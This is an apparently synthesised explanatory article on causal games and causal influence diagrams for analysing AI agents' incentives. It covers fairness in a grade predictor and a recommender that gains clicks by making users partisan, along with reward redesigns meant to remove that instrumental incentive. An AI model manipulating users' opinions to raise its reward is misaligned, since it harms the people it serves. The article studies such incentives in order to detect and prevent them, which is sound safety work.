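# Causal games and the analysis of AI agents' incentives, compared with graphical games and action-graph games

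## Games, incentives and the diagrams that represent them

Causal games are diagrams of situations in which several decision-makers (people, firms or AI systems) each make a choice and get a result that depends partly on what the others choose. AI safety researchers use them, and a simpler one-agent version, to study systems that pursue an objective. They want to know what such a system will gain by influencing, and what its choices will respond to, once it operates among people and other systems. Designers would like to know this before deployment because an objective that looks harmless can reward behaviour nobody asked for.

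*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses two examples. In the first, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades, and wants it to predict accurately without treating students differently by gender or race. In the second, an algorithm picks posts for a user in order to get clicks. Its designers want it to pick posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that make the user's clicks more predictable. In both cases, the designers know the objective and have a rough idea of how the surrounding world works, but they have no way to work out from this how a system that pursues the objective well will behave.

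How a situation is represented affects what an analyst can learn about an agent's incentives. Suppose political posts earn a recommender algorithm more clicks than apolitical ones. A table of the expected clicks for each kind of post is enough to predict which posts an optimal recommender will show. But the user may simply like political posts, or the posts may shift the user's opinions and thereby produce the extra clicks. Only in the second case does the algorithm gain clicks by changing the user's opinions, and the table can't distinguish the two cases because it leaves those opinions out. A diagram can distinguish them by representing the second case with an arrow from posts to opinions and another from opinions to clicks.

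### Games, payoffs and equilibria

In mathematics, a game consists of a set of players (or agents), the actions available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player. A player's policy, which game theorists usually call a strategy, gives the probability of each action in every situation the player might face.

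Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, illustrate this with a version of the game of chicken. A deterrer threatens to retaliate against any attack, and an adversary attacks or holds back without knowing whether the threat is real or a bluff. If the adversary attacks and the threat is real, each side loses 1,000. If the adversary attacks and the threat is a bluff, the adversary gains 1 and the deterrer loses 1. If the adversary holds back, the deterrer gains 1 and the adversary loses 1 when the threat is real, and both get 0 when it is a bluff.

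A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, such that no player can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own policy. The deterrence game has two equilibria without randomness, one in which a committed deterrer faces an adversary who holds back and one in which a bluffer faces an attacker. In a third, each side takes its aggressive action with probability 1 in 1,000. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. The definition does not determine which of several equilibria will be played, so a question like "what would happen if we changed this rule?" may have more than one correct answer.

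The obvious way to store a game is as a full table of payoffs. With n players and m actions each, there are mⁿ combinations of actions, and each needs a payoff for every player, so the table has n × mⁿ entries. With two actions per player, ten players need 10,240 entries, twenty need about 21 million, and thirty need about 32 billion. Kearns, Littman and Singh (2013) start from this problem in *Graphical Models for Game Theory*, first published in 2001. Drawing the game as a tree, with a branch for every possible move, does not help much. Koller and Milch (2001) point out in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* that if every path through a tree contains the same sequence of decisions, the number of end points is exponential in the number of decisions.

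Compact representations avoid this explosion in size by storing only direct dependencies. In most real situations, a player's payoff depends directly on only a few other players, and a fact depends directly on only a few other facts, so this can save an enormous amount of space. Modellers can store different kinds of dependency, and their choice also determines which questions they can use the model to answer.

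### The job market as a graph

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduces causal games with a hiring example, which *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) credits to the economist Michael Spence's 1973 signalling game. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, hopes to get a job at a firm. The worker can first go to university, but will suffer through three years of study, more so if they are lazy. The firm prefers hard workers, but its automated hiring system can observe only the worker's education, not their temperament.

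Five variables describe the game:

- T, the worker's temperament, which is hard-working with probability p;
- D1, the worker's decision whether to go to university;
- D2, the hiring system's decision whether to offer a job;
- U1 and U2, the payoffs of the worker and the firm.

Seven arrows connect the nodes. T points to D1, U1 and U2. The arrow to D1 is there because workers know their own temperament when they decide. D1 points to D2 and U1. D2 points to U1 and U2.

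A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy one's by 2. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 (a missed opportunity) from rejecting a hard worker. Each player's payoff is the sum of the amounts that apply to them.

| Temperament | University | Job offer | Worker's payoff (U1) | Firm's payoff (U2) |
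|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | Yes | Yes | 4 | 3 |
| Hard-working | Yes | No | −1 | −1 |
| Hard-working | No | Yes | 5 | 3 |
| Hard-working | No | No | 0 | −1 |
| Lazy | Yes | Yes | 3 | −2 |
| Lazy | Yes | No | −2 | 0 |
| Lazy | No | Yes | 5 | −2 |
| Lazy | No | No | 0 | 0 |

Two missing arrows matter as much as the seven in the graph. There is no arrow from T to D2 because the hiring system does not observe temperament. There is none from D1 to U2 because the degree itself is worth nothing to the firm, which should care about it only as evidence of temperament.

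### Probabilities on a graph

A graph like this one is a directed acyclic graph, which means that its edges are arrows and no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B and B is a child of A. The descendants of A are all the variables reachable from A by following the arrows.

Such a graph becomes a Bayesian network when each variable has a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of the variable's values for each combination of its parents' values. The probability of any complete outcome is the product of the relevant entries, one from each table. This representation is compact. Ten yes-or-no variables can combine in 1,024 ways, so a full description of their joint probabilities takes 1,023 numbers. If no variable has more than two parents, the tables need at most 40 numbers.

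The job market becomes a Bayesian network only once the agents choose their policies, which supply the tables for D1 and D2. Suppose that half of all workers are hard-working, that workers go to university exactly when they are hard-working, and that the firm offers a job exactly when it sees a degree. Every variable then has a table. The worker gets 4 half of the time and 0 the other half, so the worker's expected payoff is 2, and the firm's is 1.5. These policies are not a Nash equilibrium, because a lazy worker gets 0 by staying at home but would get 5 − 2 = 3 by going to university.

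Some facts about probability follow from the arrows alone, whatever the tables contain. The tool for finding them is d-separation. A path, for this purpose, is any route along the edges, with or against the arrows. A set Z of observed variables blocks a path if either of these holds:

- the path contains a chain A → B → C, or a fork A ← B → C, and the middle variable B is in Z;
- the path contains a collider A → B ← C, and neither B nor any descendant of B is in Z.

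Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. In that case X and Y are independent given Z under every choice of tables. If some path stays open, X and Y are dependent given Z under at least one choice of tables, though perhaps not under the actual one. Likewise, most proofs about incentives that use only the graph can rule out an incentive but can't show that one exists under the actual tables.

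In the job market example, D1 d-separates T from D2. Observing D1 blocks the chain T → D1 → D2, and every other path between T and D2 is blocked because it passes through U1 or U2 as an unobserved collider. So, as Hammond and colleagues note, once an outsider knows that a worker went to university, learning that the firm also hired the worker adds nothing about the worker's temperament. This holds for all policies, including irrational ones.

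Colliders behave the opposite way, because evidence about a shared effect can link its causes. The firm's payoff, for example, depends on both the worker's character and the firm's decision to make an offer. Suppose an outsider knows only that the firm made a loss, so it either hired a lazy worker or turned away a hard-working one. If the outsider then learns that the firm made an offer, the worker must be lazy.

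### Interventions and structural causal models

Nothing so far requires an arrow to run from cause to effect. A network with the arrow between T and D1 reversed could reproduce the same frequencies of temperament and education, so it could still be used to predict one from the other. But it would give the wrong answer about what would happen if a government sent everyone to university, because it implies that a degree makes people hard-working.

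The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator marks the difference. The expression do(Y = y) stands for an intervention from outside that sets the variable Y to the value y. To compute its effect, cut every arrow into Y, fix Y at y, and leave all the other tables as they were:

Pr(v | do(Y = y)) = the product of Pr(value of V | values of V's parents) over every variable V other than Y,

for outcomes in which Y = y, and zero for all others. A soft intervention is gentler: it swaps Y's table for a different one and need not fix Y at a single value. A Bayesian network that gives the right answer for every do-intervention is a causal Bayesian network.

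Under the illustrative policies above, observing a decision and intervening on it lead to different expected payoffs. Someone who observes a worker at university can infer that the worker is hard-working and so has a payoff of 4. Under do(D1 = university), half the students are lazy, but the firm still follows its rule and hires everyone with a degree, so the average payoff is (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5. This calculation holds the firm's rule fixed. A firm that knew about the intervention might well stop trusting degrees, a complication that doesn't arise in causal models without strategic agents.

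Answering questions about what would have happened in a particular case requires a richer model, the structural causal model. The version that Everitt and colleagues use has four parts: a set of exogenous variables, which stand for everything the modeller leaves out; a set of endogenous variables, which appear in the diagram; a function for each endogenous variable; and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another. Each function determines its variable's value from the values of that variable's parents and one exogenous variable. All the randomness therefore comes from the exogenous variables, whose values together determine the value of every endogenous variable.

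For the recommender, the user's opinion is a function of the posts shown and of unmodelled facts about that user, and the clicks are a function of the posts, the opinion and other unmodelled facts. To work out how many clicks the same user would have made after seeing different posts, an analyst first updates the probabilities of the unmodelled facts based on what actually happened, then intervenes to change the posts, and then computes the resulting clicks.

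The model also supports nested counterfactuals, such as how many times the user would click on the usual posts if they held the opinion that other posts would have produced. This isolates the part of the posts' effect on clicks that comes from changing the user's opinion. Researchers can therefore define an incentive to manipulate the user and distinguish it from an incentive that has manipulation only as a by-product.

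### From influence diagrams to causal games

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with two extra kinds of variable: decisions, which have no probability table until the decision-maker picks one, and utilities, which record payoffs. The ordinary variables are called chance variables. An arrow into a decision, called an information edge, shows what the decision-maker observes before choosing. The arrows in an influence diagram are not necessarily causal. When they are, the diagram is called a causal influence diagram, which Everitt and colleagues use for a single agent.

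Multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) extend influence diagrams to several decision-makers. A MAID is a pair (G, θ). The graph G contains a set N of agents and a directed acyclic graph over variables V, which divide into chance variables X, decision variables D and utility variables U. Each decision and utility variable belongs to one agent. The parameters θ give a conditional probability table for each chance and utility variable.

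A decision rule for a decision variable gives the probability of each action for each combination of values of that variable's parents, that is, for each thing the agent might observe. An agent's policy is the set of its decision rules. Given one policy per agent, written together as π, the MAID turns into an ordinary Bayesian network with the joint distribution

Pr(x, d, u; π) = ∏ Pr(v | parents of V) × ∏ π(d | parents of D),

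where the first product runs over chance and utility variables and the second over decisions. An agent's expected payoff is the expected sum of its utility variables. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if each agent's policy maximises that agent's expected payoff given everyone else's, which is the earlier definition in new notation.

Hammond and colleagues then define a causal game as a MAID such that, for any choice of policies π, the resulting network is a causal Bayesian network. (A structural causal game is the analogous object whose resulting models are structural causal models, so it can also handle counterfactuals.) A causal game is drawn in the same way as a MAID, but the modeller makes a stronger claim, because the arrows must give correct predictions about interventions under any policies, not just those that produced the data. Designers of AI systems need this, since training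 may well find a policy that nobody has seen before.

### Where the diagrams came from

Influence diagrams began as a way to represent decision problems compactly. *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard, Matheson and colleagues, 2006) dates their first use to 1973, in a study of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf that had too many scenarios for a conventional decision tree. The study also measured the value of information from the US Defense Intelligence Agency.

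Koller and Milch had a similar motive when they added further agents in 2001. They wanted to represent and solve games efficiently. In their leading example, n landowners along a new road each decide what to build, and each cares about a few neighbouring plots. The size of the MAID grows in proportion to n, while any game tree for the same situation grows exponentially. (They concede that the advantage can reverse. Where a game stops early on some branches and runs long on others, a naive MAID can be exponentially larger than the tree.)

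Decision analysts had drawn one-agent influence diagrams to help people make good decisions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) used them to work out what an artificial agent might want to observe or influence, based on the structure of the diagram and without exact probabilities. Everitt and colleagues refined the definitions in 2021, and the 2023 paper on causal games combined this work with multi-agent research.

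*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Koller and Milch with the first synthesis of Pearl's causality and game theory. That seems too generous, because arrows between chance variables in their multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) need not be causal, and Hammond and colleagues class MAIDs among models that support predictions but not, in general, interventions.

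Theorists still use the diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states its problem in causal influence diagrams, and *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses MAIDs to study interventions on the strategies of agents that learn at the same time. However, Vonk and colleagues found in 2025 that practical applications of causal game theory were still limited.

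### The rivals

Graphical games and action-graph games are alternatives to causal games that represent only payoff dependencies. Kearns and colleagues introduced graphical games, which have one node per player. Each player's payoff table covers only that player and its neighbours. *Computing Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* (Bhat and Leyton-Brown, 2012; first presented in 2004) introduced action-graph games, which have one node per action. An action's payoff depends only on how many players chose each neighbouring action.

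Advocates of causal games claim three advantages over such models. Causal edges let analysts predict the effects of interventions. Information edges show what each agent knows when it acts. In the job market example, the missing edge from T to D2 means that whoever chooses D2 does not observe T. Graph tests can find possible incentives from the arrows alone, which helps designers who can sketch how a system fits into the world but cannot estimate the probabilities. However, the proofs for these tests in *Agent Incentives* cover only one agent making one decision, and Hammond and colleagues describe the extension to several agents as a priority for future work and "by no means trivial".

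The advantage of graphical games and action-graph games over causal games is that they can represent large games compactly. *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* (2014) states that storing a graphical game with n players and m actions each takes on the order of n × mᵏ numbers, where k is the size of the largest neighbourhood, counting the player itself. A game with twenty players, two actions each and neighbourhoods of four takes 320 numbers, compared with about 21 million for the full table.

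A MAID can also exploit that sort of locality, as the road example shows, but crowds are harder to represent compactly. Suppose an agent and fifty others each have two possible actions, and the agent's payoff depends on how many of the others choose the same action as it does. If this is drawn directly as a causal game, the agent's utility variable has 51 parents and a table of 2⁵¹ rows, more than two thousand trillion, unless the modeller adds variables to keep a running count. An action-graph game needs only 102 numbers, one for each combination of the agent's two actions and the possible counts from 0 to 50.

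## Four kinds of incentive and the graph tests for them

The strongest results about incentives in causal diagrams cover the simplest case, in which one agent makes one decision. *Agent Incentives* defines four properties that a variable can have in such a diagram. A variable has value of information if the agent would gain by knowing it, and a response incentive if the agent's decision reacts to it. It has value of control if the agent would gain by influencing it, and an instrumental control incentive if the agent's decision already influences it in a way that benefits or harms the agent. Each property has a test that uses only the diagram's arrows.

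The agent sees the value o of its observations O, makes a decision D according to its policy π, and receives a total utility U. A model M is a structural causal model in which D has no function until the agent adopts a policy. One setting of all the exogenous variables in M is written ε. V*(M) is the highest expected utility that any policy can achieve in M, and a policy that achieves it is optimal.

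A graph admits an incentive if at least one model with that graph produces it. All four tests are sound, meaning they flag every incentive that the graph admits, and complete, meaning they flag no others.

### Value of information

A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by observing it before deciding. Take a variable X that is not a descendant of D, since an agent cannot observe the consequences of a decision it has yet to make. X has value of information if

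V*(M with the arrow X → D) > V*(M without the arrow X → D).

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the example of a player who scores 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed and 0 for a wrong guess. Seeing the coin before guessing raises the player's expected score from 0.5 to 1, so seeing it is worth 0.5.

The graph test for value of information first adds the arrow X → D if it is missing. The graph admits value of information for X unless the decision D and the other observations together d-separate X from every utility variable downstream of D. The test conditions on the other observations because the agent already has them, so X must add something new. It also conditions on D, because otherwise the path X → D → U would make X and utility dependent just because the agent reacts to X. It excludes utility variables that are not downstream of D because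 the agent's action cannot change them.

Soundness follows from what d-separation means. If d-separation holds, the relevant utility has the same distribution whatever X is, given the action and the other observations. The best action therefore doesn't depend on X either, so an agent that ignores X loses nothing.

Completeness is harder to prove. When d-separation fails, X and utility are dependent in some model, but X may not affect which action is best. If utility equals D + X, for example, X affects utility but the highest available D is always best. The proof therefore has to construct a model in which X changes the best action. This is easy if X points directly at utility, since X can be a fair coin that the agent is rewarded for matching. It is harder if the only open path runs through a collider that the agent observes, as in X → W ← Y → U. In that case, let X and Y be independent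 fair coins, let W record whether they match, and give the agent utility 1 for guessing Y correctly. Neither W nor X alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it, so observing X as well as W raises the agent's expected utility from 0.5 to 1. Carey notes that an attempted proof from 1999 established only the dependence, and knows of no correct proof before the one in *Agent Incentives*.

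### Response incentives and the reduced graph

Some of the observations an agent already has may fail this test. Deleting the arrow into D from each one that fails produces the reduced graph, which two of the remaining tests use.

The graph test makes it safe to delete several arrows at once, even though two observations can each be useless given the other and still be useful together. For example, if two thermometers always show the same temperature, someone who can read one does not need the other, but a person who throws both away loses information. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) proves the lemma behind this in an appendix. If any open path connects a pair of observations to utility, then part of it runs from one of the pair to utility without passing through the other, so at least one of the two passes the test. Both thermometers pass, because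 a graph does not show that their readings always agree.

A variable X has a response incentive if every optimal policy changes its decision under some change to X. More exactly, for every optimal policy π there must be an intervention g on X and a setting ε such that

D(g, ε) ≠ D(ε).

Here D(ε) is the agent's decision in circumstances ε, and D(g, ε) is the decision it would take in the same circumstances after the intervention, with its policy unchanged.

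The graph admits a response incentive on X exactly when the reduced graph contains a directed path from X to D. To see why the test is sound, recall that some optimal policy ignores every useless observation. Under that policy, a change to X can alter the decision only by altering a useful observation, which it cannot do if the path is missing. One optimal policy that does not respond is enough to defeat the definition. (It doesn't follow that all optimal policies ignore X. An agent that is indifferent between two actions could use X to break the tie.)

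To prove completeness, it is again enough to find numbers that produce the incentive. Suppose an agent earns 1 for guessing a hidden coin and observes a report W of the coin, which is correct unless a fault X reverses it. The fault never occurs without an intervention. Every optimal policy repeats the report, so an intervention that causes the fault changes the agent's guess. X therefore has a response incentive, even though the agent would gain nothing from observing X, since X never varies on its own.

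A response incentive can be desirable or worrying. An AI system that is supposed to shut down on request ought to respond to the request, and Carey connects response incentives to that kind of obedience. But designers may worry that a system will respond to an applicant's race or gender.

### The grade predictor

In the university example from *Agent Incentives*, race affects which high school an applicant attended, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their university grade. Gender affects none of these. The predictor observes the applicant's high school and gender, and its utility is the accuracy with which it predicts the grade.

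The arrow from gender to the prediction fails the value-of-information test because every route from gender to accuracy runs through the prediction. The arrow from high school passes because the route through education and grade stays open. The reduced graph therefore keeps the path race → high school → prediction but has no path from gender to the prediction, so it admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

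This bears directly on counterfactual fairness, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy π is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute A if

Pr(D(a′) = d | o, a; π) = Pr(D = d | o, a; π)

for every decision d, every pair of attribute values a and a′, and every observation o that can occur together with a. D(a′) is the decision the same person would have received if their attribute had been a′. Everything downstream of the attribute, including what the system observes, changes along with it.

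*Agent Incentives* proves that if there is a response incentive on A, every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to A, and that if there is none, at least one optimal policy is fair. Kusner and colleagues had already shown that unfairness is possible only if A is an ancestor of the decision. Both race and gender are ancestors in this example, so a predictor could be unfair with respect to either, but only unfairness with respect to race can be necessary for optimal accuracy.

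To illustrate the result with invented numbers, suppose there are two racial groups of equal size and two schools, one strong and one weak. Each applicant has a hidden number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that represents everything besides race that affects which school they attend. Members of the first group attend the strong school if their number is below 0.75, and members of the second if it is below 0.25. Students from the strong school get high grades 80% of the time, and students from the weak school 30% of the time. The best predictor forecasts high grades for everyone from the strong school and low grades for everyone else, and it is right 75% of the time.

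An applicant from the first group who attended the strong school has a hidden number below 0.75. In the second group, they would have attended that school only if their number was below 0.25, which has a probability of one in three. So with a different race, the same applicant would probably have received the opposite prediction. A different gender would not have changed the prediction.

*Agent Incentives* proposes hiding the high school from the predictor, which removes the path from race to the prediction and therefore the response incentive. In the invented example, the predictor can then do no better than forecast a high grade for everyone, and its accuracy drops to 55%.

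The change also gives race a value of information. When the predictor could see the school, knowing race as well would not have improved its predictions of grades. Without the school, a predictor that knew applicants' race would be right 62.5% of the time, 7.5 percentage points more than one that didn't. The redesigned system can't respond to race, but any new input that correlates with race would help it predict grades, so a designer who later adds a postcode field may bring the problem back.

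It is also debatable whether the original predictor needed fixing. Carey and colleagues discuss an alternative standard under which a system has an incentive to be unfair only if the attribute has both value of information and a response incentive. The reasoning is that a system with nothing to gain from inferring someone's race has no incentive to treat people differently because of it. The original predictor meets that standard. Others would judge each causal path separately and ask whether the influence of race through schooling is unfair. People have to make that judgment themselves, because the graph can only show which paths exist.

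### Value of control

A variable has value of control if the agent would do better by setting how that variable behaves. Let g be a soft intervention on X that leaves its parents the same, and let U(g) be the agent's utility after it. X has value of control if

max over π and g of E(U(g); π) > max over π of E(U; π).

In the coin game, the value of control is 0.5 for a player who cannot see the coin, because a player who could place it heads up would always guess right. In the invented school example, the grade predictor would be right 80% of the time instead of 75% if it could send every applicant to the strong school.

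In a post for non-specialists, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a gardener, Mr Jones, who decides whether to turn on his sprinkler after seeing the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived. His utility depends on the grass, which depends on the sprinkler and the weather. He would gain from controlling the weather, and also from controlling the forecast, because he could make it more accurate. The forecast example shows why the definition allows soft interventions. Fixing the forecast at "sunny" every day would make it worthless, but a new function that ties it more closely to the weather would help him.

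The graph admits value of control for X exactly when the reduced graph contains a directed path from X to a utility variable. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* gave this test in 2019, under the name "intervention incentive". According to Carey, the only graphical rule known before then was that X must be an ancestor of utility. The newspaper meets that older rule, because it is an ancestor of the grass through the sprinkler decision, but it fails the new one. The arrow from newspaper to sprinkler is useless, so the reduced graph omits it and no path from the newspaper to utility remains. Mr Jones therefore has no reason to want control of the newspaper.

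The test is sound because intervening on X does not add any arrows, so the useless observations stay useless and some optimal policy ignores them. If X has no path to utility in the reduced graph, X cannot affect utility under that policy, so the agent could have achieved the same utility without the intervention. The proof of completeness has two cases. If a path from X to utility avoids the decision, the proof uses a model in which X is normally 0 and each later variable on the path copies the one before it, so the agent gains 1 by setting X to 1. If the path runs through the decision, the proof uses a model in which the intervention improves what the agent knows, as with the forecast.

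### Instrumental control incentives

A variable can have value of control even if the agent could never influence it. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always benefit from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if it had no way to make that happen. To predict behaviour, an analyst needs to know which variables the agent's decision can affect to its benefit or detriment.

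The instrumental control incentive captures this with a nested counterfactual, the utility the agent would get if only X behaved as though it had taken a different decision. To compute it for a variable X and an alternative decision d, run the same situation three times:

1. Let the agent decide as usual in circumstances ε, and record its utility U.
2. Keep ε, but set the decision to d. Record only the value that X takes, X(d).
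3. Keep ε and the agent's usual decision, but force X to take the value X(d). The utility in this run is U(X(d)).

X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy π, there are some observations o with positive probability and some alternative decision d such that

E(U(X(d)) | o; π) ≠ E(U | o; π).

Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and another that affects it in every other way. X has the incentive if the first copy affects utility. Statisticians who study mediation call this effect a natural indirect effect.

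The published example is the content recommender, whose posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. Suppose three imaginary users start out moderate. Political posts make each of them partisan, and apolitical posts leave them moderate. The table gives their clicks, including for a case that never happens, in which a user sees political posts but stays moderate.

| User | Apolitical posts, moderate opinions | Political posts, partisan opinions | Political posts, moderate opinions |
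|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 13 | 8 |
| Ben | 10 | 17 | 12 |
| Cleo | 10 | 13 | 15 |

A recommender that maximises clicks shows all three users political posts. Its utility from Ana is then 13. If her opinions had been those that apolitical posts produce, the same political posts would have yielded only 8. The recommender gains the difference of 5 by changing her opinions, so it has an instrumental control incentive on them. The same is true of Ben, for whom the two utilities are 17 and 12.

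The same is true of Cleo. Her political posts earn 13 clicks but would have earned 15 if they had left her opinions unchanged. The recommender shows her the posts even though it loses clicks by changing her opinions. The definition requires only that the two expected utilities differ, in either direction, so an instrumental control incentive does not prove that the agent benefits from its influence, let alone that it is "trying" to exert it.

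Carey compares the notion with formal definitions of intent, which are stricter. Under one definition, an agent that chooses one policy over another intends to influence X if, without that influence, the chosen policy would be no better than the alternative. Ana's case meets this definition because, without the change in her opinions, political posts would get 8 clicks and apolitical posts 10. Ben's case doesn't, because political posts would still get 12 clicks, and neither does Cleo's. Yet the graph test for intent is the same as the test for an instrumental control incentive, so an analyst can't distinguish the three users from the arrows alone.

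The graph test for an instrumental control incentive is the simplest of the four. The graph admits this incentive on X exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility variable that passes through X or ends at it. If no directed path runs from D to X, then X(d) is the same as X, and the third run repeats the first. If no directed path runs from X to utility, then forcing X to a different value does not change the agent's utility. To prove completeness, take a path D → … → X → … → U, let D be 0 or 1, let each variable on the path copy the one before, and set everything else to 0. The agent's only optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If the agent still chooses 1 but X is forced to the value it would have had under D = 0, the utility is 0.

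This test can use the original graph because removing useless observations wouldn't change the result. It would only delete arrows into D, and a path that starts from D can't return to it.

### Changing what the recommender earns

Designers can't prevent posts from affecting users' opinions, but they can choose the reward. Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual clicks, with the predictions computed from a model of the user's original opinions. Changed opinions then have no path to the reward, so the instrumental control incentive on them disappears.

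In the example, the recommender would now compare 8 predicted clicks from political posts with 10 from apolitical ones, so it would show Ana apolitical posts.

The fix depends on how developers build the click predictor. If they train it on data from users whose opinions had already shifted, its predictions will include the effect that the designers wanted to exclude. Carey and colleagues suggest a model that treats posts as independent of one another, or one trained by showing each user a single post. They also warn more generally that removing the incentive on one variable is of little practical use if another variable can act as a proxy for it.

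In the 2024 version, Carey restates the reward as the clicks that users would give if they had seen inert content that didn't change their preferences. This is a cleaner target, but nobody can observe it, since users click according to their actual opinions. Experiments can't reveal it without further assumptions. Carey cites later work that gives one plausible set of assumptions, under which an analyst can infer opinions from gradual changes in a user's behaviour.

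Ben's case shows a different weakness in the redesigned recommender. His predicted clicks are 12 for political posts and 10 for apolitical ones, so the recommender still shows him political posts and he still becomes partisan. The change in his opinions is now a side effect from which the recommender gains nothing. Carey therefore defines an impact incentive, which exists when every optimal policy moves a variable by more than a chosen distance from where some baseline policy would have left it. A graph admits an impact incentive when both the variable and some utility variable are downstream of the decision, and the redesign does not remove this incentive.

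Designers who worry about side effects can subtract a penalty for moving opinions away from the baseline. But the reward then depends on opinions again, which creates an instrumental control incentive to keep them near the baseline. Carey thinks this is suitable if the designers want the system to resist drift from any source, such as other people's radicalising content. If users should be free to change their minds, the predicted-clicks approach is better, but it works only if opinions are robust to influence that nobody is optimising for. Carey regards it as an open question when that holds.

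### Telling the four apart

The next table applies the four tests to Mr Jones's garden and to the grade predictor. In this version of the garden example, groundwater, which Mr Jones cannot observe, also affects his grass.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Groundwater | Yes | No | Yes | No |
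| Newspaper | No | No | No | No |
| Grass | Not applicable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Race, with the school visible | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Race, with the school hidden | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Mr Jones would like to know the groundwater level, but he cannot react to it because, unlike the weather, it affects nothing he sees. By contrast, when the predictor can see the school, its decision reacts to race through the school, although knowing race as well would add nothing.

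For an unobserved variable, then, a positive result on one of the two information tests is little help in predicting the result of the other. But if the agent already observes a variable, and observing it raises the best achievable utility, every optimal policy must respond to it.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe instrumental control incentives as a refinement of value of control, limited to variables the agent can influence. This holds for the graph tests, since any variable that passes the instrumental control test also passes the value-of-control test, but it doesn't hold for every model. If X copies the agent's decision and utility copies X, the agent can already set X as it likes. Further control then has no value to the agent, but X still has an instrumental control incentive. An analyst who measured only value of control would overlook X, even though the agent controls it completely.

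### What the tests leave open

A positive result means that the graph admits an incentive, but the system being analysed may not have it. In ordinary causal graphs, two variables that are not d-separated are dependent under almost all parameter values, and Carey suggests that a similar argument might show how often admitted incentives are actually present. For value of information and response incentives, the answer can't be as strong as "almost always". Suppose watering the grass is worth 10 to Mr Jones in sunshine and 4 in rain, and costs him 1. He should water every day, so the forecast is worth nothing to him, and this remains true if the numbers change slightly. An "almost always" result seems more plausible for instrumental control incentives, because they require only that two expected utilities differ, not that the best action changes.

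The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is. A recommender that gains five clicks per user by changing opinions can have the same diagram as one that gains a single click per million users. To compare them, an analyst must estimate the strength of each causal effect. But with enough experimental data, an analyst may be able to measure unfairness or manipulation directly, as Carey observes, and then the graph tests add little.

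All four definitions concern optimal policies, so even the negative results may not hold for a system that behaves suboptimally. A predictor that has learned badly may rely on gender even if this doesn't make it more accurate, and whether trained systems come close enough to optimal behaviour is an empirical question. The results also depend on the diagram, which for value of information only has to represent the probabilities correctly, but for the other three notions must have causal arrows.

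Two correct diagrams of the same system can imply different incentives. Carey's example, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is a system trained by Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action will bring and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is the agent and reward is its utility, its action affects the next state of the world, which affects the reward, so the next state admits an instrumental control incentive. An analyst could instead treat only the component that picks the action as the agent, with the estimate as its utility. The estimate depends directly on the current state and the action, so the next state is not on a path from decision to utility, and the incentive disappears. The system behaves the same way under both descriptions, and any harm it does to the next state may be just as finely tuned to its objective.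 An analyst who wants to find no such incentive could therefore draw the agent's boundary narrowly.

Most systems make more than one decision, and the incentives at one decision can depend on the policy at another. Carey illustrates this with a lock that opens only if an agent enters 9 and then 9 again. If the agent enters 9 first, the second digit has an instrumental control incentive, because it determines whether the lock opens. If the agent enters 8 first, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is, so the incentive is absent. The single-decision tests can still rule out response and instrumental control incentives. The analyst treats every decision except one as a chance variable and applies the test to the resulting graph. If the test rules out the incentive there, that decision has no such incentive whatever the agent does at the others.

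## Why the edges must be causal

Of the four incentives, only value of information can be analysed without causal arrows. The others need them because questions about incentives concern what would happen if a variable changed by a particular route. For instance, an instrumental control incentive on a user's opinion depends on how many clicks a recommender would get if the opinion changed and the posts did not. Causal games are preferable to models that record only payoffs because two games can have the same payoffs for every combination of actions even though the actions produce those payoffs by different routes. Any method that uses only the payoffs must give the same answer for both games, so if the right answers differ, it gets at least one of them wrong.

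The definitions already given establish the premise about questions. A single example is enough to establish the premise about games.

### Two games with one payoff table

Two platforms share a user, and each posts either neutral or polarising content. Let k be the number of platforms that post polarising content. The user becomes extreme with probability 0.2 + 0.3k and otherwise stays moderate.

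In model A, extreme users click more. Each platform gets 10 clicks, plus another 10 if the user is extreme. In model B, polarising posts draw clicks from users of all opinions, and each platform gets 12 + 3k clicks.

| Platforms that polarise (k) | Chance of an extreme user | Expected clicks per platform, model A | Expected clicks per platform, model B | Model A, opinion held moderate | Model B, opinion held moderate |
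|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
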